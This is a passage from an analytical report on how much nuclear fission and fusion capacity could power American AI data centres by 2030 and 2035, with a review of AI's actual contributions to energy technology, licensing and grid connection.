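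Uprates raise the output of working reactors, typically by replacing turbines, generators and other equipment. Google's 20-year contract with Constellation supports 890 MW of uprates at 11 reactors (Patel, 2026, *Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates*). Amazon signed a similar contract for 190 MW at the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. Walton (2026) calculates in *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM* that the two contracts together support almost 1.1 GW.

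Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* gives a price of $4.3 billion for Google's 890 MW of uprates, or about $4,800 per kilowatt, compared with nearly $16,000 for Vogtle. Uprates carry less risk of delay because they don't need a new site or design, but they are limited by the number of reactors with room for improvement.

### New designs

TerraPower is building the first large American plant of a new type, a 345 MW sodium-cooled reactor called Natrium, at Kemmerer, Wyoming. It originally planned to open the plant in 2028. In December 2022 it announced a delay because it couldn't get fuel, and in March 2024 it expected to start operating as early as 2030, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer*. The plant is now due to open in 2031.

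Regulators reviewed TerraPower's construction permit in 18 months instead of the planned 27, according to World Nuclear News' *TerraPower starts construction of 'first US utility-scale advanced nuclear plant'*, so licensing did not cause the latest delay. AI tools that shorten such reviews would have saved at most 18 months on a project lasting about a decade.

TerraPower began full construction of its Kemmerer plant in April 2026. *TerraPower breaks ground on a rarity* (News From The States) reports that building is expected to take 42 months. In September the main contractor, Bechtel, left after it and TerraPower failed to agree on terms for the next phase. TerraPower told World Nuclear News that the schedule would not change (*Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project*, 2026). *Kemmerer Plans For 1,600 Nuclear Plant Workers In Limbo* (Meadows, 2026) reports that by mid-October TerraPower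 had not named a replacement and plans to house 1,600 workers were uncertain. The 2031 date now looks optimistic.

The main project Amazon is backing, a plant in Washington State with small gas-cooled reactors from X-energy, is further behind. In November 2026, X-energy was still hiring a company for design and engineering work, according to World Nuclear News' *X-energy selects Fluor for second Xe-100 project* (2026).

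The federal government has met one nuclear deadline. In May 2025 President Trump ordered that three test reactors reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) reports that four did so, one each from Antares, Valar Atomics, Deployable Energy and Aalo Atomics. Aalo took eight months from breaking ground to criticality.

This is an exception to the record of delays, but the milestone was modest. *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* (Acharya and Tamborrino, 2026) describes what comes next as "the hard part". Aalo's demonstration was at "zero power", meaning the reactor produced almost no heat. A commercial plant has to run at full power for years, which puts much more strain on its fuel, materials and cooling. Most of the 11 projects that the department selected for its pilot programme in August 2025 missed the date.

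The administration's larger targets are to have ten large reactors under construction by 2030 and 400 GW of nuclear capacity by 2050, about four times today's. *Nuclear developers hit Trump’s July 4 deadline* (Patteson, 2026) reports that it plans to lend $17.5 billion towards the ten reactors. At Vogtle's price, the reactors would cost $175 billion. A reactor begun in 2030 would open in 2035 at Zhangzhou's pace and in 2040 at Vogtle's, so this programme will probably add no capacity before 2035.

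### New fission capacity for AI by 2030 and 2035

Technology companies have announced dates for several contracts with developers of new reactors:

| Buyer and developer | Capacity | Announced dates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Kairos Power | 0.5 GW | first 50 MW in 2030, the rest by 2035 |
| Meta, Oklo | 1.2 GW | in stages from 2030 to 2034 |
| Meta, TerraPower | 0.7 GW, with options on 2.1 GW more | from 2032, options by 2035 |
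| Amazon, X-energy (Washington State) | up to 1 GW | 2030s |

These add up to about 5.5 GW by 2035 if Meta exercises its options and Amazon's plant is fully open by then. Meta also has a contract with the power company Vistra for 0.4 GW of uprates in the early 2030s.

These dates need to be corrected for delays. Natrium's schedule has already stretched from seven years to ten, a factor of 1.4, and Vogtle's schedule doubled. If the new projects take 1.4 times as long as planned, only reactors now due by about mid-2033 will open by the end of 2035, nine years from now. If they take twice as long, only those due by mid-2031 will.

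If Oklo and Kairos add capacity steadily between their first and last scheduled dates, about 0.5 GW is due by mid-2031 and 1.8 GW by mid-2033. Utilities cancelled about half of all past American reactor orders, so it is reasonable to halve these figures to about 0.2 GW and 0.9 GW.

The next table combines this with the restarts and uprates. It excludes Palisades because its output goes to other customers. It assumes that half of Constellation's uprates are due by 2030, and that delays push some of those into the following years.

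| | 2030, as announced | 2030, corrected | 2035, as announced | 2035, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts | 1.5 GW | 1.5 GW | 1.5 GW | 1.5 GW |
| Uprates | 0.5 GW | 0.3 GW | 1.5 GW | 1.5 GW |
| New designs | 0.3 GW | 0 | 5.5 GW | 0.2–0.9 GW |
| Total | 2.3 GW | 1.8 GW | 8.5 GW | 3.2–3.9 GW |

The forecast for restarts needs no correction at these dates, because Duane Arnold would be running in 2030 even with a one-year delay like the one at Palisades. The estimate for new designs is the least certain because it is based on the records of two projects and a wave of cancellations that happened when electricity demand was slowing. Demand is now rising and the buyers are far richer, so fewer cancellations are likely. If several companies could repeat Aalo's eight-month build with a reactor that produces commercial power, the estimate for 2035 would be much too low.

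American AI data centres would need 100 GW in 2030 if Epoch AI's trend continues. Even the announced fission total for that year is small by comparison, and the corrected total of 1.8 GW is less than 2% of what they would need. A timeline model with a milestone before 2030 can treat new fission as negligible, but one that runs to 2035 should include a few gigawatts, mostly from old reactors.

AI companies can also buy the output of reactors that are already running. Meta has contracted for about 2.2 GW of existing output from Vistra, and Amazon for 1.9 GW from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. These contracts increase the buyer's share of the supply, but other customers must then get that much electricity elsewhere. A modeller who forecasts total supply and then AI's share of it should count them only in the second step.

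## How accurate fusion forecasts have been

Physicists have been predicting commercial electricity from fusion since the 1950s, but no fusion plant has yet supplied any. Forecasters also expected far more fission plants than utilities built.

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The nuclei repel each other, so the fuel must be extremely hot, dense enough for frequent collisions, and confined long enough for many nuclei to fuse before the heat escapes. IFP's *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024) describes the triple product, which is temperature times density times confinement time, as a common measure of a reactor's performance. Another measure, scientific gain or Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put into the fuel. A power plant needs a Q well above 1 because it loses energy when it turns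 heat into electricity and must also run its own heaters. *Fusion breeding and pure fusion development perceptions and misperceptions* (2022) uses the example of ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, which should produce 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of heating, a Q of 10. At one-third efficiency, that fusion power would make about 170 MW of electricity, but the heaters could draw 150 MW. On those assumptions, a plant needs a Q of more than about 9 to produce net electricity.

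### Predictions since the 1950s

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that scientists would learn to control fusion "within the next two decades", as Gateway House quotes him. Time reported that some colleagues found this highly optimistic, but that he insisted he was being conservative. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, called fusion power a long-range project.

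Bhabha had some reason for optimism. Physicists had built a fission reactor four years after discovering fission, and the hydrogen bomb had taken less than three years to develop. But the hot, electrically charged gas in a fusion machine, called a plasma, proved unstable and leaked out of its magnetic field much faster than theory predicted.

The other forecasts in the table come from IFP, *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* (2021), Science News and Long Now.

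| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lyman Spitzer, Princeton, early 1950s | prototype reactor at 100 million degrees within a decade | machine reached 1 million degrees |
| Homi Bhabha, 1955 | fusion power by 1975 | none |
| A 1960 report | about 250 fusion plants in Europe by 1980 | none |
| David Rose, 1968 | fusion on the grid between about 1993 and 2003 | none |
| Ed Moses, National Ignition Facility, 2010 | fusion power possible in the 2010s | ignition in a laboratory in 2022, no electricity |

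### The 1976 plan and its funding

The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) was more careful than any of these. It gave five dates for a demonstration plant, depending on how hard the government tried:

| Level of effort | Demonstration plant |
|---|---|
| Research at an arbitrary level | perhaps never |
| Moderate expansion | early 21st century |
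| Aggressive | 1998 |
| Accelerated | early to mid-1990s |
| Maximum effective effort | about 1990 |

The planners put the total cost at about $15 billion in 1978 dollars, roughly $75 billion today. *Energy Balance Within Thermonuclear Reactors* (2021) gives $3 billion a year for 26 years, apparently in recent dollars, as the slowest pace that would have worked. According to *History of Prime Movers*, the United States spent an average of $1 billion a year on fusion from 1975 to 1982 and $300 million to $400 million a year from 2000 to 2012. Congress appropriated 40% less for the 1996 budget than the Department of Energy had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*.

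The government chose something like the lowest level of effort, which the planners had warned might never produce a power plant. Defenders of the plan can therefore argue that it was never wrong.

But the planners also wrote that their dates depended on physics results, and that more or less optimistic assumptions would change them substantially. Several machines that were funded missed their goals or reached them late. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton and the Joint European Torus (JET) in Britain both aimed for a Q of 1, and neither reached it. Both were tokamaks, ring-shaped magnetic chambers that are the most common fusion design. The National Ignition Facility in California, which uses lasers instead of magnets, aimed for ignition by 2012 and achieved it ten years late. More money would probably have brought fusion closer, but these results make it doubtful that money alone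 would have produced a plant in the 1990s.

The defence also doesn't help modellers who need a date, because a forecast that depends on funding requires them to forecast the funding too.

### ITER's schedules

ITER is a better test of whether money explains the delays, because 35 countries have kept paying for it. *Energy Balance Within Thermonuclear Reactors* cites a 1997 source that expected it to be running by 2010. The project has since set these dates:

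| Schedule set in | First operation | Fusion with deuterium and tritium |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

Between 2010 and 2024, ITER's planned date for first operation moved back by 15 years, so ITER was slightly further from starting at the end of that period than at the beginning. The comparison is a little unfair, since the machine due to start in 2034 will be more complete than the one planned for 2025. The date for operation with deuterium and tritium slipped by 12 years. ITER is also an extreme case of the large, one-off plants that tend to have the worst cost overruns, so its record may be a poor guide to smaller machines.

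### A study of past predictions

*How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) collects 45 publications from 1986 to 2022 with estimates of how far off fusion was. It fits separate trends for demonstration and commercial plants. The table shows its figures for the first fusion electricity and the arrival date each one implies.

| Approximate year | Years away | Implied arrival |
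|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 |

Takeda and colleagues conclude that progress is accelerating and that the old joke about fusion always being 30 years away is wrong. The expected date did stop moving back after 2013. However, on the study's straight-line trend, the forecast time to a demonstration plant fell by only 2.5 years per decade, whereas accurate forecasts would have fallen by ten. The expected date therefore moved back by 7.5 years per decade.

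The data can't support much extrapolation. The straight line reaches zero in about 2105, and the curve used for the table, which fits better, does so in about 2031. The straight-line trend isn't statistically significant, and about a dozen of the 45 entries are versions of the joke, such as a 2003 remark that fusion "has been 50 years away since I was a boy". Takeda and colleagues counted these because they assumed that an author who repeats the joke shares its outlook.

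In *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026) plot a similar collection that runs to 2025. They conclude that a conventional magnetic reactor won't be available in the foreseeable future. They are not neutral, since they favour rival methods driven by lasers and particle beams, and Rafelski is named on patents for some of them.

### Measured progress

Fusion experiments have improved greatly even though the forecasts failed. In 1968 Soviet tokamaks reached 10 million degrees and confined their plasma for up to 20 milliseconds, compared with one million degrees and one millisecond in Princeton's best machine. By 1996 a tokamak at Princeton had exceeded about 460 million degrees.

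That figure comes from Wurzel and Hsu (2025), *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, which tracks results across dozens of experiments. They warn that a high triple product can be misleading, because extra density or confinement can't make up for a low temperature. One experiment at Sandia National Laboratories reached the triple product usually associated with a Q of 1, but at about an eighth of the assumed temperature. In their 2021 paper, *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, they write that these physical conditions are only one of many equally important factors that determine whether a design becomes commercially viable.

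Tokamaks set their records for triple product in 1996 and for gain in 1997, when JET reached a gain (Q) of 0.63, according to Rafelski and Steinmetz. JET's later runs, which were designed for long pulses rather than high gain, reached 0.33 in 2021 and 0.37 in 2023. The 2023 run released a record 69 megajoules of heat, or 19 kilowatt-hours. The gain record has lasted nearly 30 years mainly because nobody has run a larger tokamak on tritium.

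The biggest recent advance came from lasers at the National Ignition Facility. On 5 December 2022, they delivered 2.05 MJ to a fuel capsule, which released 3.15 MJ of fusion energy, a Q of 1.5. By April 2025 the facility had reached a Q of 4.13, and eight of its shots had exceeded 1.

These gains leave out the electricity that powers the lasers, about 300 MJ per shot. The fusion energy was about 1% of that in 2022, and still under 3% at a Q of 4.13. A plant that turned a third of its heat into electricity would need a Q of about 440 just to power lasers this inefficient, or about 30 if the lasers turned 10% of their electricity into light. According to Rafelski and Steinmetz, a power plant would also have to fire more than once a second. The facility's record yield, repeated once a day, would average 100 watts.

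Any plant that burns tritium also has to make its own. Rafelski and Steinmetz estimate that a 1 GW plant would use about 160 kg a year. The laboratories they list each hold less than 100 grams. Designers plan to surround the reactor with lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. A machine could therefore reach a high Q and still be years from running as a power plant.

### Private companies' dates

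Private developers have promised much earlier dates than government programmes, and have missed them too. The first three rows come from *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* by Manheimer (2024), who expects all the fusion start-ups to fail.

| Company | Promise | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Helion | a Q of 1 by 2017 | not achieved |
| Tri Alpha, now TAE | commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020 | none |
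| Lockheed, 2014 | prototype in five years, commercial use within ten | none |
| Helion, 2021 | net electricity from its Polaris prototype as soon as 2024 | goal weakened |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2021 | a Q above 1 from its SPARC tokamak in 2025 | still to come |

Helion, which Sam Altman of OpenAI backs, has the earliest date for a commercial plant. It has a contract to supply Microsoft with electricity from Orion, a 50 MW plant it is building in Washington State. As late as summer 2025, Helion said Orion would deliver electricity by 2028. On its website, it now promises only "initial operations" that year, and an executive has ruled out full power before 2029 or 2030 (Neuhauser, 2026, *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*). The contract requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028, but it is unclear whether the plant has to supply any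 electricity by then.

Helion has also lowered its goal for Polaris from net electricity to "demonstrating electricity from fusion". The machine could meet the new goal while using far more electricity than it produces.

Two 2026 papers question the physics of Helion's design. Timothée Nicolas found that a reactor like Polaris probably wouldn't release enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. Helion's design also requires the fuel's nuclei to stay much hotter than the surrounding electrons, and Karl Lackner found that this probably isn't possible in a working plant. Helion replies that it can recover electricity more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and can do so before the nuclei cool. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because Helion publishes less about its research than its competitors do.

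Regulators and investors have been more encouraging. Orion received two state licences in June 2026, and Helion says it is the first company anywhere with the approvals needed to build and operate a fusion plant (World Nuclear News, *Fusion plant clears regulatory milestone*, 2026). By September, Helion's latest funding round had reached $500 million (Stiffler, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*, 2026).

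Commonwealth Fusion Systems relies on better-tested physics. SPARC is a tokamak like JET, but much stronger superconducting magnets let it hold a denser plasma in a smaller machine. The company later moved its target for a Q above 1 to 2027. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, published on its blog in August 2026, still described this as a future achievement (Shankland, 2026). The company said it raised another $1 billion in July, bringing its total to $4 billion (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). That total is the entire budget so far of the most valuable private programme. It is about a twentieth of what the 1976 planners thought a demonstration plant would cost, though the company can build on 50 years of research since then.

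Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to open its first commercial plant, the 400 MW ARC, in Virginia in the early 2030s, and Google has agreed to buy half the output. The company has already applied for a grid connection (August, 2026, *Less Than 10 Years?*). Applying before SPARC has worked is sensible because the queue is long, but the application isn't evidence that ARC will be ready.

Other expectations vary widely. In a 2022 industry survey that Takeda and colleagues cite, three out of four companies expected to generate power in the 2030s. IFP thinks at least one company will probably build a working reactor, and that the harder question is whether it can compete on cost. Rafelski and Steinmetz would be surprised if no reactor unrelated to ITER were operating before 2039. *Fusion breeding and pure fusion development* predicts no pure fusion power this century.

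### Fusion power for AI by 2035

Helion has also announced a 500 MW plant for the steelmaker Nucor, with a target date of 2030. Orion, ARC and the Nucor plant would together supply 0.95 GW.

The expected time for SPARC to reach a Q above 1 has grown from four years to at least six, a factor of 1.5. The expected time for ITER to begin operating, measured from its 2010 schedule, has grown from nine years to 24, a factor of 2.7. The next table applies these factors to the time remaining from the end of 2026, assuming that Orion is due at full power in mid-2030 and ARC in mid-2032. It also assumes that, if Orion slips, Helion waits for it to work before building a plant ten times its size.

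| Plant | As announced | Delayed like SPARC | Delayed like ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion, 0.05 GW | 2030 | 2032 | 2036 |
| ARC, 0.4 GW | 2032 | early 2035 | 2041 |
| Nucor plant, 0.5 GW | 2030 | after 2035 | after 2035 |
| Total by the end of 2035 | 0.95 GW | 0.45 GW | 0 |

BloombergNEF expects American data centres of all kinds to reach 194 GW in 2035. The announced fusion plants would cover 0.5% of that, or 0.2% with delays like SPARC's. Both figures are generous because they assume that every machine eventually works and sends all its output to data centres, although Nucor wants its plant to power steelmaking.

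Other developers also have plans for the 2030s, but adding them would barely change the result. Ten plants the size of ARC would supply 4 GW, or 2% of the total, and to open by 2035, most of them would have to start construction before the first had run for long. A timeline model that ends in 2035 can leave fusion out. In a model that runs into the 2040s, fusion belongs in the upper part of the range for energy supply, with a substantial chance that it still contributes nothing.

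## What AI has done so far for energy technology

AI has controlled the plasma in working fusion machines and drafted part of a reactor licence application in a day, but neither has added electricity to a grid. AI has helped data centres mostly by improving code and cooling, which lets them do slightly more computing with the same power supply.

### Controlling fusion plasmas

A tokamak's magnetic coils need constant adjustment because the plasma can drift into the wall within milliseconds. Engineers usually design separate controllers for the plasma's position, shape and current, and may have to redo much of that work for a new shape. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a single neural network that replaced these controllers. Researchers at DeepMind trained it by trial and error in a simulator, then connected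 it to TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne, Switzerland. The network read the sensors and set the voltages on 19 coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several shapes and briefly kept two separate plasmas in the chamber at once.

The network made new plasma shapes easier to try, but the experiment wasn't designed to achieve a higher gain. A follow-up by Tracey and colleagues, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, addressed the method's limited accuracy and long training times. In simulations, the new version improved shape accuracy by up to 65% and learned new tasks at least three times as fast. Tests on TCV supported those results.

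An experiment on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, is closer to what a power plant would need. At high pressure, a plasma can develop a tearing instability, in which its magnetic field lines break and rejoin, letting heat escape and sometimes ending the run. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes two neural networks used to prevent this. One predicted the instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead, and the other adjusted the heating beams and the plasma's shape to keep the predicted risk below a set level while holding the pressure high. Higher pressure means more fusion power, so a reliable version would let a plant run closer to its limits.

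The DIII-D result comes from a small number of runs on one machine. The networks were also trained on records from earlier DIII-D experiments, and a new tokamak starts with no such records of its own.

Simulation is one way around that problem, and it is central to the partnership that Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced in October 2025. DeepMind's free plasma simulator, TORAX, lets Commonwealth test operating plans for its SPARC tokamak on a computer before trying them on the machine. The partners are also looking for the settings that would produce the most fusion energy, and are training controllers to keep heat from damaging the walls. This work could save experimental time on SPARC, but nobody can say how much until the machine has run for a while.

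### Searching for new materials

GNoME, a Google DeepMind system for materials research, predicts whether a crystal would be stable, meaning that it wouldn't break down into other compounds. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) reported 2.2 million candidate structures and judged 381,000 of them the most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. The candidates included 528 possible lithium-ion conductors, which could be useful in batteries.

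Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two materials chemists, examined the list in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and others contained radioactive elements too rare for practical use. The stability calculations may still be correct, because a stable crystal can be impossible to make cheaply or worse than existing materials for every use.

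The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, is meant to close the gap between predicting a material and making it. Software chooses a recipe, robots mix and heat the powders, and a machine-learning system identifies the result from its X-ray pattern. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the laboratory made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

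In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the A-Lab's results and concluded that it had found no new materials. In about two-thirds of the claimed successes, they thought the lab had probably made a known compound in which atoms of different elements share the same positions at random. The predictions were based on an ordered arrangement, and the automated analysis did not detect the difference. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab, accepted that a human could analyse the samples better but defended the demonstration as a whole. The robots did make dozens of compounds without help, so the dispute is mainly about whether the software identified them correctly.

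One AI search has led to a working battery. In 2024 Microsoft and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory screened 32 million candidates for a solid electrolyte, the part of a battery that ions move through. They narrowed the list to 18 and made one that could reduce a battery's lithium use by up to 70% compared with some existing designs. Test batteries made with it powered a light bulb. A manufacturer would still need to know how long the material lasts over thousands of charges and what it costs by the tonne. Neither GNoME's list nor the A-Lab's results included a battery or solar material in production.

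### Writing and checking documents

The largest time savings are in paperwork. The first three rows of the table come from Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog* and pv magazine USA's *Grid operator PJM enters collaboration to streamline interconnection applications* (2025). The last row comes from *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026), a presentation from Argonne National Laboratory.

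| Task | Usual time | With AI or automation | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft one chapter of a reactor licence application | 4–6 weeks | about a day | one test |
| Check an application to connect to the grid | weeks | minutes | tool in use |
| Study a large group of grid connections | nearly 2 years | 10 days | repeat of a finished study |
| License a new reactor design | 7 years | 15 months | researchers' estimate |

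The Department of Energy tested AI for drafting reactor licensing documents with two national laboratories, Microsoft and Everstar, a start-up that makes AI tools for the nuclear industry. Everstar's tool turned a preliminary safety analysis of a gas-cooled reactor into 208 pages in the format that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires. According to Nuclear News, the document was only chapter 5 of a licence application, though FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* calls it a licence application.

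An expert reviewer considered the tool's safety document about as good as a first draft. The tool had trouble distinguishing a reactor's safety limits from its normal operating ranges, which is a serious mistake in such a document. The comparison of one day with several weeks also seems to leave out the time experts spent writing detailed instructions for the tool and checking its output. Besides being faster, the tool listed information that the original analysis lacked. The Department of Energy (2026) cites a study in which AI could halve both drafting time and regulatory review, but describes this as a potential saving.

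Dave's estimate covers the whole exchange between a company and its regulator. An analysis of more than 1,200 documents about advanced reactors found that 95% of these interactions raised no issue that would block approval. Dave proposes letting AI agents handle such exchanges and estimates that this would cut the cost of a licence from $500 million to $28 million. The time saving is less clear, because a cut from seven years to 15 months is 82%, but the presentation's conclusion gives 65%, perhaps from a different starting point. Regulators often learn that a question is harmless only after someone has answered it, so the 95% figure doesn't show that humans could safely skip those exchanges.

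### Faster reviews at the nuclear regulator

The best evidence from real licensing is a June 2026 statement by the NRC's chief data officer, Basia Sall, that AI was shortening reviews. The headline of the article reporting it, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026), puts the reduction at months. But the NRC made other changes at the same time. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) found that parallel reviews, better management and changes to an advisory committee's role had already cut construction permit reviews by up to eight months. AI probably contributed little to that reduction, because the NRC delivered its first internal AI tool, SimplifAI, only in 2025 and planned to expand AI in licensing in 2026.

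SimplifAI could help most with uprates, which are likely to add more nuclear capacity by 2030 than new reactor designs will. Nakanishi reports in *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* that an uprate application covers about 120 technical areas and goes through 17 NRC branches. The agency wants to finish each review in under 12 months. Its staff use SimplifAI to check that applications are complete, compare them with earlier ones and prepare for meetings. Nakanishi gives no figure for the time saved and lists tracking successes as a future step. Even a much faster review would bring an uprate forward only if the plant's new turbines and generators arrived in time.

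Operating nuclear plants also use AI. Axios' *Microsoft, Google and others seek to flip the nuclear-AI script* (2025) reports that California's Diablo Canyon plant was using Atomic Canyon's software by 2025. The company has since launched an assistant for the whole American fleet, and World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) reports that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and EPRI helped develop it. An assistant can save staff time, but it can't add much electricity because these reactors already run close to full output for most of the year.

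Claims for other permits are even weaker. Microsoft, which sells the software, estimates that it will save 25–75% of the cost of compiling permit documents, a very wide range. Writing the documents is often not the slow part of permitting. The developers of OpenAI's New Mexico campus produced permit applications without trouble, but pollution limits, a pipeline route and the state's supreme court caused delays.

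### Connecting power plants to the grid

PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, uses an AI tool called HyperQ to read power-plant developers' applications of up to 6,000 pages and flag errors. Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company, built the tool. When the collaboration began in 2025, Google's *Our investment in AI-powered solutions for the electric grid* said it would bring new capacity online "far faster".

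PJM received 811 applications in its first cycle under new rules. It said in April that HyperQ was already pointing reviewers to the sections they needed to check, and it expected shorter study times (PJM, 2026). In August, PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted* (2026) still described measuring the tool's effect as work for the rest of the cycle. The accepted projects haven't finished their studies, so HyperQ can't have helped any of them open early yet.

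Reading applications is a small part of the process. PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026) reports that the three phases of its main engineering study took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days in an earlier cycle, or 455 days in total. Saving a few weeks on documents would shorten that only slightly. Of the 306 projects in the first phase, only 130 were still in the third, so engineers spent much of their time on projects that later left.

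Automating the engineering study could save far more time. MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, took nearly two years to study one large group of projects by hand. Software from Pearl Street Technologies reproduced the study in ten days with "largely similar results", according to a letter from David Rosner, a federal energy commissioner. The comparison slightly overstates the software's advantage, because engineers had already collected the data and knew roughly what the answer should be. Small differences in the results can also matter, because these studies help decide which developer pays for a new line. Rosner calls the software automation, which doesn't necessarily mean it uses machine learning.

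The biggest cut in study time that PJM has proposed doesn't depend on AI. In November 2026, PJM asked federal regulators to approve a process that would reduce the projected study time from two years to one (PJM, 2026). Engineers would study power plants and large customers together instead of separately, and developers would have to show earlier that they had the money and were ready to build. As at the NRC, a modeller who credited the whole improvement to AI would overstate AI's contribution.

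Faster studies also don't guarantee that projects get built. Canary Media's *PJM has finally greenlit a lot of new clean power* reports that renewable and battery projects totalling over 50 GW are cleared to connect in PJM's region, but according to PJM, their developers still need permits, equipment and finance.

### The Genesis Mission's first year

The US government has put many of these efforts into one programme, the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy has led since November 2025. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the programme's targets include commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s.

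After a year, the Genesis Mission has mostly handed out money. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported 278 awards worth $250 million by July, averaging about $0.9 million, with most going to small teams in a first phase. The largest project is a three-year, $60 million effort to deliver nuclear facilities faster and more cheaply. Officials showed the programme's computing platform in a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience. By October the total had risen to 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

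In the platform's first tangible demonstration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons used it to design a flight test vehicle called Aires Tide more quickly and cheaply than usual (NNSA, 2026). That work was unrelated to energy supply. AIP reported that Darío Gil, who runs Genesis, told Congress the department had also built some systems in which supercomputers conduct experiments and act on the results without human direction. Other projects he described were still in progress.

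Progress towards doubling scientific productivity will be hard to check because there is no agreed way to measure it. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026) announces a new initiative to study how research works, partly in support of that goal. In November 2026, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). If the reports are right, some of the programme's results will come at the expense of other research.

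Prometheus, a related programme at Idaho National Laboratory, is still only a plan. It is meant to apply AI to manufacturing, inspection and the order of construction work, as well as to licensing documents. Construction is a more important source of delay than licensing. The Vogtle reactors lost years during construction, so even a modest improvement there would save more time than an instant licence application.

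### The IEA's estimates for 2035

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates what would happen if companies and grid operators widely adopted existing AI applications. Better control of heating, cooling and lighting in buildings could save about 300 TWh of electricity a year, an average of 34 GW. AI and remote sensors could also free up as much as 175 GW of capacity on existing transmission lines. A line can safely carry more current when wind or cold air cools it, but operators usually apply a cautious fixed limit because they don't know the line's temperature.

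The 175 GW is extra capacity on power lines around the world, not extra generation. It would help most where power plants can already generate more electricity than the local lines can carry. The building savings could free electricity for other customers, although few of those buildings are next to a data centre that needs more power.

These figures come from a scenario of wide adoption, and the agency saw no momentum towards it. It listed poor access to data, missing digital equipment and a shortage of skills among the obstacles. Its estimates therefore show how much the technology might save if those obstacles disappeared, and are a poor forecast of actual savings.

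### Getting more computing from the same power

AI companies can use improvements to their own data centres without waiting for a permit or a grid connection. In 2016 DeepMind reported that machine learning had cut the electricity used for cooling at a Google data centre by up to 40%, and total overhead, which also includes electrical losses, by 15%. At a site where overhead is a sixth of facility power, which is typical of large cloud companies by Epoch AI's method, a 15% cut would save 2.5% of the site's power. A company can make that saving only once at each site.

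Google has also used AI to design chips. Its AlphaChip system decides where to place blocks of circuitry, and several generations of Google's AI chips have used its layouts. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021) reported layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human engineers. Other chip-design researchers questioned whether AlphaChip outperformed existing commercial software, and Google replied that their tests had left out an important training step. The published results don't isolate how much electricity the layouts save.

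The clearest measurements come from AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, automated tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. Google used it to improve the rule that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. Some machines run out of memory while their processors have spare capacity, and a better match between jobs and machines uses that capacity. The new rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources and had been running for over a year when Google announced it.

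AlphaEvolve also made one important calculation in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their total training time by 1%. A large gain on a single task often makes little difference overall because the task is only a small part of the whole process.

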